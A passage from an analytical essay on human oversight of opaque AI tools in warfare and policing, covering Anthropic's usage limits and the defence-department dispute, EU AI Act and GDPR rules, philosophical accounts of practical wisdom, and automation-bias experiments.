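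There is a good argument for standards here, because the technology is changing quickly and a treaty is hard to amend. A rule written around today's targeting software could forbid a later system that hits fewer civilians. But standards work best when somebody later decides what they require. In ordinary civil law, courts do this for the duty to act reasonably in thousands of cases, and people can learn from the decisions. Courts very rarely review the approval of a weapon, and much of the evidence is secret, so each defence ministry may be able to decide for itself what "appropriate" human judgement means.

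The ICRC's limits on area and duration would be easier to check, because an investigator could compare the authorised hour with the time of the strike. Its proposed ban on unpredictable weapons leaves states to agree how much uncertainty makes a weapon unpredictable. Bans can also gain exceptions. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) would let states keep small numbers of weapons that cannot be used lawfully, for training and for developing countermeasures. Acheson reports that some observers were concerned about this exception and that one argued for removing the paragraph.

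### Limits set by a supplier

Companies that make a tool can also restrict its use. In July 2025 the US defence department signed a contract worth up to $200 million with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic did not allow its models to be used in mass surveillance of people in the United States or in fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the department asked its AI suppliers to permit any lawful use, but Anthropic would not drop the two limits.

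Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended them in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to assemble scattered data into a picture of someone's life. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote the same day that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, but that it would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions.

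The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. According to The Cove, a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused Anthropic's request for an emergency stay. The two courts were considering different legal powers, so Anthropic won a temporary halt to only some of the government's measures.

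The presidential memorandum of June 2026 then made the department's view general policy. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), agencies must write contracts that prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, and commanders remain personally accountable. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this provision as largely a response to the Anthropic case.

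A supplier has some reason to prefer a fixed rule. It usually can't see classified operations, so it can't judge individual uses, and it may know more than its customer about how the model fails. The department's strongest objection is to the supplier's authority, since voters can remove a government that makes bad military decisions but not a company's management. A supplier's rule also applies to every commander, including one with a lawful and urgent reason for an exception.

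The danger that a company might switch off a system during an operation is separate from the question of which uses a contract allows. A contract can forbid a use without giving the supplier any means of interrupting the service, and the government can seek guarantees that the service will continue without demanding that the supplier permit every lawful use.

Parnell's statement implies that the two limits would have restricted the department little at the time. They would have mattered if its policy changed, and four months later the president ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09. OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the department in late February, tried to guard against policy changes differently. It allowed the department to use its models for all lawful purposes, but the contract refers to the 2023 directive by date. OpenAI says any use of its models under the contract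 must therefore meet the 2023 standards, even if the department later relaxes them.

### Human oversight in EU law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates tools according to their use. It bans a few uses, including relying solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. This ban has applied since February 2025. It does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime, so whether the ban applies depends largely on what evidence the human had before using the software.

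Many other police and court tools are "high-risk", which means that the Act allows them on conditions. Under Article 14, makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to do the following:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
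- stop the system.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Most of these requirements are standards, because "effectively" has no fixed measure. Article 14 also contains a definite rule, which requires two people to verify certain biometric matches before anyone acts on them.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on what a system is used for, so an army could use a face-matching program without complying with the Act, but a police force that used the same program to investigate burglaries would have to comply.

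Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. An organisation might hope to avoid the article by having an employee sign off each result. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company.

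A woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the figure. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither SCHUFA nor the lender would have to answer for the decision, because the lender often couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing.

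The ruling's test is what people do with a score, whatever their job descriptions say. It leaves unclear how strongly they must draw on the score for the ruling to apply. An employee who rejects 2% of the tool's recommendations may be approving the rest without thought, or the tool may be right 98% of the time. The ruling also does not directly govern police work, because police data falls under a separate EU directive, which restricts solely automated decisions in a similar way.

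### Whether required review can make things worse

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that governments rely too heavily on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. He objects first that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, because they miss the tool's mistakes and often override it when it was right. He also argues that requiring a human reviewer makes a flawed tool look acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about accuracy or bias by pointing out that a human makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the officials who bought the tool.

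Suppose a tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer corrects 20 of those mistakes but also wrongly overrides 2% of the 900 correct results, which adds 18 new mistakes. The agency can now say that a trained person checks every decision, although the review has only reduced the number of mistakes from 100 to 98.

Green would require an agency to justify using a tool at all and to show by experiment that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review this evidence, and the agency could not adopt the tool without their approval. If the evidence showed that the people overseeing the tool rarely caught serious errors, the agency could not cite their oversight as a reason to adopt it.

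One reply is that catching errors is only part of a reviewer's job. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person may also be there to explain a decision, treat the subject with dignity, take responsibility or slow the process down. A defendant may reasonably want to address a judge even if the judge is no more accurate than the software. They too criticise laws that add a human without working out what that person is for, and want lawmakers to regulate the person and the machine as one system.

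The totals in the example can also mislead, because the mistakes may not be equally serious. If the reviewer prevents 20 wrongful arrests and causes 18 brief delays in finding real suspects, the review may be well worthwhile. An agency can use this argument only if it has measured both kinds of mistake, which is much of what Green asks for.

The AI Act partly addresses Green's second objection, since human oversight is only one of its conditions. Makers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, check the quality of their data and reach a suitable level of accuracy. Article 14, on human oversight, mentions automation bias. But the Act does not generally require an agency to show by experiment that its reviewers catch the tool's errors, and a reviewer can have the training and authority to override a tool but still be poor at judging when to do so.

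## Practical wisdom in deciding whether to use an opaque tool

A reviewer who has the authority to override a tool but keeps doing so at the wrong times lacks what Aristotle called practical wisdom. Some philosophers now argue that armed forces should rely on this quality when they use opaque tools, because rules alone are not enough. Part of their argument is ethical and very old, and the rest consists of claims about fatigue and intuition that psychologists can test.

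### Aristotle's account

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from scientific knowledge and technical skill. Scientific knowledge concerns things that cannot be otherwise, such as the sum of a triangle's angles, and a teacher can prove them to a student. Technical skill is the ability to make something, such as a house. Practical wisdom is the ability to reason well about what to do when things could turn out in more than one way and no proof is available. An engineer may understand the mathematics of face matching and have the skill to build a good program, but still have poor judgement about when the police should use it.

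Deciding whether to use an opaque tool takes knowledge of particular cases as well as general knowledge. In Aristotle's example, a man who knows only that chicken is wholesome is more likely to make people healthy than one who knows that light meat is wholesome but not which meats are light. Young people can be excellent mathematicians but not practically wise, because it takes years to become familiar with particular cases. Aristotle therefore advises listening to experienced people even when they can't prove what they say, since experience has given them "an eye" for what is right.

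Practical wisdom also requires good character. Aristotle uses "cleverness" to mean the ability to reach any goal, good or bad. An officer who wants to report as many strikes as possible may be very clever at choosing which alerts to accept, but his goal is wrong, so he isn't practically wise. Bad character can distort what people see. Pleasure and pain change people's opinions about what to do, though not about triangles, so an officer who wants revenge may find a doubtful match convincing.

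Aristotle considers the objection that people could perhaps just obey someone who has practical wisdom, as patients get healthy by obeying a doctor without learning medicine. The objection applies equally well to obeying software. Part of his answer is that a good person must choose the right action for its own sake, which someone who acts unwillingly or in ignorance does not do. This gives the officer a reason to care about her own judgement, but it matters less to the man she is about to arrest, who mainly needs the decision to be correct.

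In an earlier chapter, *Of equity*, Aristotle says that a judge who corrects a general law should decide the case as the lawmaker would have done if he had been present. Aristotle compares this kind of correction to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to follow the shape of a stone. The comparison also suggests a weakness of flexible standards, because a ruler that bends to fit every stone can't show that a stone is crooked. An inspector has the same difficulty judging whether officers misused a tool if the officers' only instruction was to use it wisely.

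### McDowell on why virtue cannot be written down

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, holds that a kind person's knowledge is an ability to see what a situation requires, which no list of principles captures. She reliably notices when somebody's feelings call for attention, and acts accordingly. An observer might try to list the principles she seems to be applying, perhaps without realising it, but McDowell argues that however careful the list, there would be cases in which applying it mechanically struck her as wrong.

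A judgement can be rational even if nobody can state a rule that produces it, so someone who decides without a complete set of rules is not necessarily acting on a whim. McDowell supports this with an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to count in twos reaches 1,000 and continues with 1,004 and 1,008, believing that he is doing the same as before. A teacher can give him another rule, but he has to apply that one too and may go wrong again. Even in arithmetic, then, consistency depends partly on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way.

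McDowell also discusses arguments that end with one person telling the other, "You just don't see it." The teaching handout *Virtue and reason III* (2019) explains that if principles settled every moral question, a person who failed to see the answer would only be bad at applying the principles. McDowell thinks that in some hard cases, being cleverer would not help.

Critics reply that principles need not settle cases on their own. A principle might be only that a man's being unarmed counts against attacking him, without fixing how much. People could write down many such principles, though somebody would still have to weigh them. McDowell's argument is also about virtue as a whole, and does not show that every part of an officer's job is beyond rules. Whether two photographs show the same man is a much narrower question than how to treat him. And as Schauer showed in defending rules, a rule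 that gives the wrong answer in some cases may still lead to fewer mistakes than letting everyone judge each case.

### The argument for not using opaque tools by default

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) apply these ideas to software, using the armed forces as their main example. They begin with what a targeting system may miss when it correctly identifies an enemy soldier whom the law allows an army to attack, but who is bathing or sitting in the sun. Writers on military ethics call these "naked soldier" cases. Some soldiers who had such a man in their sights have felt that they should not shoot. Philosophers disagree about whether soldiers should shoot in these cases, and Wood and Rebera do not take a side. They argue only that a person can notice the question, whereas nobody can train a targeting system on every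 fact that might bear on a decision to kill.

People can also direct this kind of attention at the tool itself. An experienced animal handler can't explain how a dog's brain works, but knows from small signs when the dog is tired, distracted or has detected something. Wood and Rebera think an operator can get to know an opaque system in much the same way, learning what it does well and how it behaves when a task is near the limit of its abilities.

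They then treat a person's judgement as a resource that is limited in any given period, used up by difficult decisions and restored by rest. A veteran may need very little of it for a decision that exhausts a beginner. When it runs out, people overlook information and make dangerous choices.

Opaque systems are risky, so Wood and Rebera conclude that the default should be not to use them. A commander should consider one when she expects she would otherwise run out of the judgement she needs for her current and upcoming tasks. Even then, she should first look for a more predictable system, or for colleagues who can take over some of the work.

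The main example is a commander watching an enemy mobilise aircraft, drones and ground forces. The enemy has not yet attacked, and she believes she can handle the situation as it is. She also believes that if the enemy opens a second front or begins sabotage behind her lines, she will no longer be able to make every important decision reliably. Her predictable systems can't lighten the load enough, and everyone above and below her in the chain of command is equally busy.

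If the second front opens, she can carry on alone and accept that her decisions will get worse, perhaps through small lapses that nobody notices until they add up. She can have an opaque system analyse the intelligence for her whole area. She can let a narrower system launch interceptors when preset conditions are met. Or she can let a system find and attack targets on its own, but only incoming missiles and drones. Wood and Rebera say that no general rule can determine the right choice, because it depends on an honest assessment of her own limits.

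The example works best if the commander decides before the attack, while she has time to think, the conditions under which the interceptors may fire. This follows Aristotle's advice to deliberate slowly and then act quickly on the conclusion. She is also writing a rule, using her practical wisdom to choose its conditions. Once the missiles are in the air, the system applies those conditions without further judgement from her.

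A default of non-use is harder to defend when a tool has a good record. Wood and Rebera at first allow for opaque systems that clearly improve outcomes, but the test they go on to develop depends instead on whether the user's judgement will run out. Suppose again that an officer is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and a tool in 95%. Over 1,000 cases, she makes 200 mistakes and the tool makes 50. Under their test, she should still work without the tool if she is well rested. Like a ban, a default of non-use makes more sense when the tool's accuracy is unknown or its mistakes would be irreparable.

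### Whether software can learn what nobody has written down

Wood and Rebera argue that the human abilities they describe can't be codified, because developers could otherwise have built them into the software, and probably would have. This argument is reasonable for programs that follow written instructions but weaker for machine learning. A system trained on enough scenes could learn to flag a bathing soldier, and a general-purpose model may well include the bath in its description of a photograph without special training.

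Some expert judgement has also turned out to be easier to write down than the experts thought. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes research on nurses in neonatal intensive care units who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. Researchers questioned them closely about particular babies and found a range of signs, some not yet in medical textbooks or journals. The researchers then used these signs to train new nurses. Kahneman and Klein hold that any reliable intuition about facts must rest on cues that somebody could in principle specify.

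None of this means that a given tool has learned what matters. A system that scores people on their phone records has no information about who is bathing, so it cannot consider that, however well it was trained. If the system is opaque, its user may not know what it has considered. Koutsikouri, Hylving and colleagues (2023), in *Seven Elements of Phronesis*, add that good judgement includes being aware of what one does not know. A skilled nurse remembers that an apparently routine case may hide something serious, whereas an automated system, they argue, works with known data towards goals someone has already set. They list emotion, sensory perception and experience among the other elements of judgement, and conclude that most of the seven do not transfer to AI. But their paper is conceptual and does not compare the decisions of nurses and machines.

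Wood and Rebera also argue that, whatever software can learn, people are good at stopping when they notice something important that they weren't looking for. But an officer can do this only if she can see the scene. If her screen shows a name, a score and a button, she is no more likely than the software to notice that the man is in the bath.

### Whether operators can know a tool as handlers know a dog

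The comparison with animal handling is appealing because handlers get reliable results from animals they don't fully understand. They do this through long practice with one animal, and they usually find out quickly whether the animal was right. For example, if a dog signals explosives in an empty training box, its handler can see the mistake.

An operator may have neither advantage. Wood and Rebera themselves note that developers may retrain a system every few weeks or months, sometimes before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version, and each update can make the operator's old impressions misleading. Software may also show no sign of difficulty. Unlike a tired dog, which slows down, a classifier can give a wrong answer in the usual time and with a high confidence score.

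The comparison would hold up better if the force tested each new version of the tool on cases with known answers and let operators practise on them, so that operators had something to learn from. The force would also learn from these tests where the tool fails, and could turn some of those findings into rules, such as a ban on using the tool in fog.

### Evidence that judgement runs out

Wood and Rebera cite no experiments for the claim that judgement is a finite supply. The claim resembles the theory of ego depletion, which holds that acts of self-control draw on a limited store of mental energy. That theory was popular for years but has replicated poorly. In 2016 the psychologist Martin Hagger and colleagues reported a joint test by 23 laboratories, with more than 2,000 participants, that found almost no effect. A larger test in 2021, led by Kathleen Vohs, also found very little. These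 results make it unsafe to assume that each decision uses up part of a store, but they do not show that a commander can work for 20 hours without harm, because the experiments measured self-control after short laboratory tasks.

A 2011 study of Israeli parole boards by Shai Danziger and colleagues seemed to show the same effect in a legal setting. It reported that the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to almost zero between one meal break and the next. Critics pointed out that the order of cases was not random, and that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last before a break. Those prisoners may have had poor chances regardless of how tired the judges were.

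The evidence on sleep is much better. In 2010, Julian Lim and David Dinges combined the results of 70 articles and found that going without sleep greatly increases lapses in simple attention but has only a small effect on the accuracy of reasoning. A tired commander may therefore miss a message before she starts to reason badly about the ones she reads. If so, she would do better to get help watching the screens than to hand over the decisions.

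People can also make only so much mental effort at any one moment. Kahneman and Klein note that checking one's own thinking takes effort, and that people do it less well while busy with another demanding task. This supports Wood and Rebera's claim that an overloaded commander is dangerous, but it leads to different advice. Using less judgement in the morning leaves a commander more for the afternoon only if judgement is a store that runs down. If the problem is too many tasks at once, she needs help at the busiest hour.

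### The judgement meter

To show what their default means in practice, Wood and Rebera imagine a meter that reads 100 when a person has full capacity for judgement and 0 when she has none left. Someone who has handed tasks to an opaque system should finish the day or mission very near 0. If she has much left, she delegated more than she needed to and should think about how to assess herself better next time. They also hope this habit will help people keep their skills.

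For example, suppose a commander expects to make 30 decisions in a day, each using 4 points. She would need 120 points but has 100. Choosing and setting up the tool uses 8 points, so she has to hand 7 decisions over to it to finish the day with exactly 0 points left. Now suppose there may also be a surprise attack, which would use another 24 points.

| Decisions handed over | Points left if there is no attack | Points left if there is an attack |
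|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | −44 |
| 7 | 0 | −24 |
| 13 | 24 | 0 |

Handing over 7 decisions is ideal under Wood and Rebera's test on a day without an attack. But the commander does not know in the morning whether an attack will come. If she hands over 13 and nothing happens, she finishes with 24 points and her delegation is unnecessary under the test, although it may have been the sensible choice. Commanders keep some troops in reserve for the same reason, and nobody regards the reserve as wasted when no attack comes.

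A better test would be whether she kept a reasonable reserve, given what she knew when she decided. The size of the reserve should depend on how likely a surprise is and how much harm a bad decision would do. Even this version is only a way of thinking about the problem, because nobody can measure the reserve.

Wood and Rebera also advise people who are temporarily tired to put off using an opaque system, if they can, until they have recovered enough to decide well. That is sensible, but it means that a commander is least fit to decide whether to use the tool when she most needs its help. This is another reason to settle the conditions for using it in advance.

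### When military intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied people who use it well, such as fire crew commanders. Klein found that these commanders seldom compare options. They recognise the type of fire, think of one plan, imagine carrying it out, and change or replace it only if they see a problem.

The two psychologists agreed that skilled intuition can develop only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Burning buildings usually meet the first condition because there are probably early signs that a floor is about to collapse. Long-term political forecasting does not meet it, and experts in one large study forecast no better than people who simply read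 newspapers.

Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker because both are uncertain but still regular enough for skill to improve the odds. They also warn that a professional may be an expert at one task and not at another. A 1992 review they discuss, by the psychologist James Shanteau, found real expertise among photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence analysts and court judges. Applying the two conditions to particular tasks is therefore more useful than asking whether officers in general have good intuition.

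| Judgement | Are there regular cues? | Is there quick, clear feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a vehicle in an aerial photograph | Usually | Yes, if trainees practise on known images |
| Sensing that a familiar street has become dangerous | Often | Often, for soldiers who patrol it regularly |
| Inferring from phone records that a man belongs to an armed group | Uncertain | Rarely |
| Sensing that an opaque tool has made a mistake | Only while the tool and its setting stay the same | Only if someone checks the outputs and tells the user |

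People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had a reputation for knowing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. A targeting unit could make a similar mistake if it recorded every man killed in a strike as a combatant. Each strike would then seem to confirm that the tool was right and that the officer was right to trust it. Twenty years of this experience would make the officer more confident but no better at judging when to trust the tool.

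Kahneman and Klein support one part of Wood and Rebera's case. Real experts are often good at recognising that a situation does not fit any familiar pattern, which is much of what an officer needs when a tool treats an unusual case as an ordinary one.

The two conditions cover only judgements that events can prove right or wrong, such as whether a building will collapse. No later event will show an officer whether she was right to spare a bathing soldier. Aristotle's requirement of good character is more relevant to such decisions, but a force can't test for character the way it can test an officer's ability to recognise a tank.

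### People who misjudge their own judgement

Wood and Rebera's default depends on commanders knowing their own limits, but people who judge other things badly are likely to judge themselves badly too. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people who lack expertise do not recognise when they don't know something, and that confidence in an intuition is an unreliable sign that it is correct.

As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He watched them in field tests, interviewed them, and felt sure he could tell how each would perform in training and in combat. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless as predictions, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

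Karlan and Allen (2022), in *Engineered wisdom for learning machines*, define practical wisdom as a broad enough range of knowledge and skill to make good judgements, together with an awareness of one's limits. They describe a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road with her bicycle. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to take over if something went wrong. The car had been driving well, so she had mostly been looking at her phone, and by the time she tried to swerve it was too late. She could override the car, but she had not allowed for the possibility that she would need to, or for how little warning she would get.

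Unlike Aristotle, Karlan and Allen do not insist that practical wisdom requires virtue. They treat it as a set of abilities that ordinary people can learn and psychologists can study separately. This makes it a more realistic aim for an organisation, but a clever officer who wants to report as many strikes as possible might also count as practically wise under their account.

Wood and Rebera rely on the military hierarchy to address the problem of poor self-knowledge. A superior who knows that a subordinate lacks the necessary judgement should take the decision away, either by giving explicit orders about the tool or by making the tool unavailable. Superiors already do this for soldiers in distress. The arrangement can be temporary for an exhausted soldier and lasting for a dishonest or reckless one.

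This helps, because another person can often see exhaustion that the exhausted officer denies. But it also relies on senior officers to judge character, and Kahneman's failed predictions were about how officers would perform. Shanteau's review also put people who select personnel among the professionals who did poorly. A superior can judge more reliably from a record of how the subordinate decided in exercises where the right answer was known. For tiredness, a rule may work better than either person's impression. Air forces limit the hours that aircrew may fly, so that a pilot's safety does not depend on him saying honestly how tired he feels.

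### Rules and character in drone crews

In *Ethics for Drone Operators*, Olsthoorn asks whether armed forces should teach drone crews mainly through rules or through virtues. Many forces now base their ethics teaching on virtues, but their traditional lists emphasise ones such as physical courage, which someone flying a drone from another continent hardly needs. Olsthoorn considers replacing these virtues with others, such as justice and restraint, or interpreting the old ones more broadly. He also considers relying instead on rules and on an impartial weighing of consequences.

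Olsthoorn illustrates the importance of character with the case of a British acting sergeant on her first day supervising the crew of a Reaper drone. She was watching a Taliban target ride a motorbike with something on the back. Everyone else present thought it was a parcel, but she insisted it was a child, and she was right. Olsthoorn calls this moral courage, and notes that she would have been just as brave if it had been a parcel. The case shows how much one person's judgement can matter, but not how often such judgements are correct, since people are less likely to retell cases where the sergeant was wrong.

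Olsthoorn's example of a good rule is the ban on torture. Armed forces do not leave this decision to individual soldiers, however virtuous, because any flexibility could quickly lead to abuse. Rules also give local people some assurance about how soldiers will treat them. They can help soldiers too, and Olsthoorn cites research in which military personnel who had no guidelines for morally difficult situations faced more dilemmas, which increased their risk of lasting psychological harm. But rules often have little effect when nobody is watching, and soldiers who are used to following them may stop noticing the moral side of what they do.

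He concludes that crews need both, along with some understanding of the pressures that lead people to behave badly. Lack of sleep, hostility from colleagues and a unit's culture may influence conduct more than character does. If so, an air force that wants good decisions about its tools should pay as much attention to shift lengths and its treatment of people who object as to its crews' virtues.

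In *Virtues and Rules in War*, Rebera and Wood (2025) reply to writers who want rules to dominate in drone warfare because rules are clearer and easier to check. They argue that both the rule and the virtuous action are obvious in easy cases, and that rules lose their advantage in hard cases, where it would matter most, because they need as much interpretation as virtues do. In 2023 a Russian conscript named Ruslan Anitin, pursued through his trenches by Ukrainian drones, raised his hands and begged for his life. The drone crew suspected a trick but hesitated, and after a short discussion their officers ordered them to take him prisoner. The law already forbade attacking a man who had surrendered, but the crew and their officers needed judgement to decide whether he really had.

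Rebera and Wood concede that virtue is not inherently a better, faster or more reliable guide than rules in hard cases. They also say that a rule giving a clear answer where virtue does not is a reason to suspect the rule. The ban on torture is a good counterexample, because it exists to give a clear answer to someone who has begun to have doubts.

Wood and Rebera (2026) present judgement as a supplement to rules and good design. Each layer of protection can miss problems, and the aim is to keep any problem from getting past all of them. A commander whose intuition differs greatly from an official rule should think again, because she may have overlooked something.

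An armed force could build on this by giving people more freedom to use their judgement to restrict a tool's use than to extend it. Any member of a crew could stop a strike because something looked wrong, as the sergeant did, but nobody could approve one that the rules prohibited. Mistaken refusals would still carry risks, since a target who escapes may kill someone the next day. The force would therefore need to review refusals as well as strikes, without punishing people for every doubt that turned out to be unfounded.

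## Reading an output: trusting too much and trusting too little

A policy that gives a crew more freedom to refuse a tool's advice than to go beyond it makes sense if people usually trust tools too much, but it could make their decisions worse if they already turn down good advice. Psychologists have studied both faults for decades, and since 2022 several teams have run experiments with military tasks, including some on soldiers and officer cadets.

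Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a tool's wrong advice, such as when a guard stops the wrong man after a false alert. An omission error is failing to act because the tool gave no alert, such as when a guard waves through a wanted man he would otherwise have recognised.

### Why people stop checking

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias in 1996 as a mental shortcut in which people rely on a tool's output instead of carefully seeking and processing information themselves. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, describe a small NASA simulator study from 1992 that fits this account. An electronic checklist recommended shutting down one engine because of fire damage, although the ordinary instruments indicated that the other engine was in worse condition. Three-quarters of the crews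 using this checklist shut down the recommended engine, compared with a quarter of the crews using a paper checklist. Recordings showed that the crews using the electronic checklist discussed much less information before deciding.

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed the same mistakes to where people direct their attention. An operator with several jobs looks less often at whatever the machine is handling, because the other jobs require more of her attention. She may even look at the right dial without taking in what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey found the effect in both experts and beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it.

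In a 2016 review of the research, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera drew attention to how hard an output is to verify. The more effort a check takes, the more likely people are to skip it, so they would tend to check a risk score less often than a face match.

Each account suggests a different remedy. If people are taking a shortcut, a force should make them search for evidence. If they are too busy, it should give them fewer tasks, and if checking is too much work, it should make checking easier.

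Skipping a check is not always a mistake. Let *e* be the chance that the tool is wrong, *k* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss from acting on it and *c* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

*ekL* > *c*.

Suppose a mistake wastes 600 minutes, a check takes 10 minutes, and checks reveal 80% of errors. If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, a check saves 24 minutes on average, so it is worth doing. If the tool is wrong in only 1% of cases, a check saves about 5 minutes, which is less than it takes. In targeting, the loss from a mistake includes people's lives, so almost any check that might reveal an error is worth ten minutes. But most of that loss falls on people other than the operator who has to do the check.

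This may partly explain why people made more errors of this kind with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied, a finding by Lyell and Coiera quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026). People can show more bias with a better tool and still make fewer mistakes overall. If a tool is wrong in 10% of cases and its users catch 60% of the errors, 4 errors per 100 cases get through. If a better tool is wrong in 2% of cases and its users catch only 20% of the errors, 1.6 get through.

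### The flight simulator experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias. In a simple computer flight simulation, eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and watched four gauges. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges were always accurate.

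There were 100 events over eight flights. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction at another six. This table is derived from average scores in *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA.

| Correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
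| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid noticed only 59% of the events it missed, while students without it noticed 97% of them. Those with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, although an accurate gauge or map was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

People who describe the experiment often leave out the bottom row. The students with the aid did better overall, because it helped them with 11 ordinary events and made them get about 6 of the others wrong. If they had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have helped overall as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five. This calculation counts every mistake equally. If a mistake caused by the aid were more than 1.8 times as bad as missing an ordinary event, the students would have been better off without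 the aid, and in a weapon system such a mistake could easily be a hundred times as bad.

The students believed the aid missed some events. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of them, when it announced 94%. People can evidently follow a tool even when they have a low opinion of it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds, though the correlation does not show which came first.

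The results fit the shortcut account better than a simple version of the attention account. If the students had stopped watching the gauges to concentrate on the joystick, they should have steered better than the others, but they did not. They also found the session just as difficult as the others did.

### Why people reject good advice

Research on trusting too little mostly began later and studied forecasting rather than flying. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict outcomes such as how well business students would do on their course. Participants could stake a bonus on a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less willing to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. They were more forgiving of a person's mistakes.

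Not everyone is averse to algorithms. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that ordinary people often gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. US national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

Trusting too much and trusting too little can be hard to tell apart, even after a disaster. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. French and Lindsay cite this as a case of automation bias, while Kahn and colleagues say the crew rejected a correct output.

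### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Most early experiments were small and used American participants. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Each person had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's, using features such as wing and tail shape.

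After five practice rounds with feedback, the participants did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden image. They gave an answer and then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The experimenters described this adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being in testing, and they decided at random whether its advice was right. The participants could then change their answer, which they did 23% of the time.

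People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer in about 20% of the rounds with AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a little more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. In their view, beginners distrust AI, people with slight experience trust it too much, and those with more experience judge it better.

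Changing an answer is not a mistake in itself, however. The advice was right about half the time, so people who changed more answers had more chances both to correct mistakes and to make them. The share of changes that replaced a wrong answer with a right one, rather than a right answer with a wrong one, is better evidence of good judgement. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, this share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

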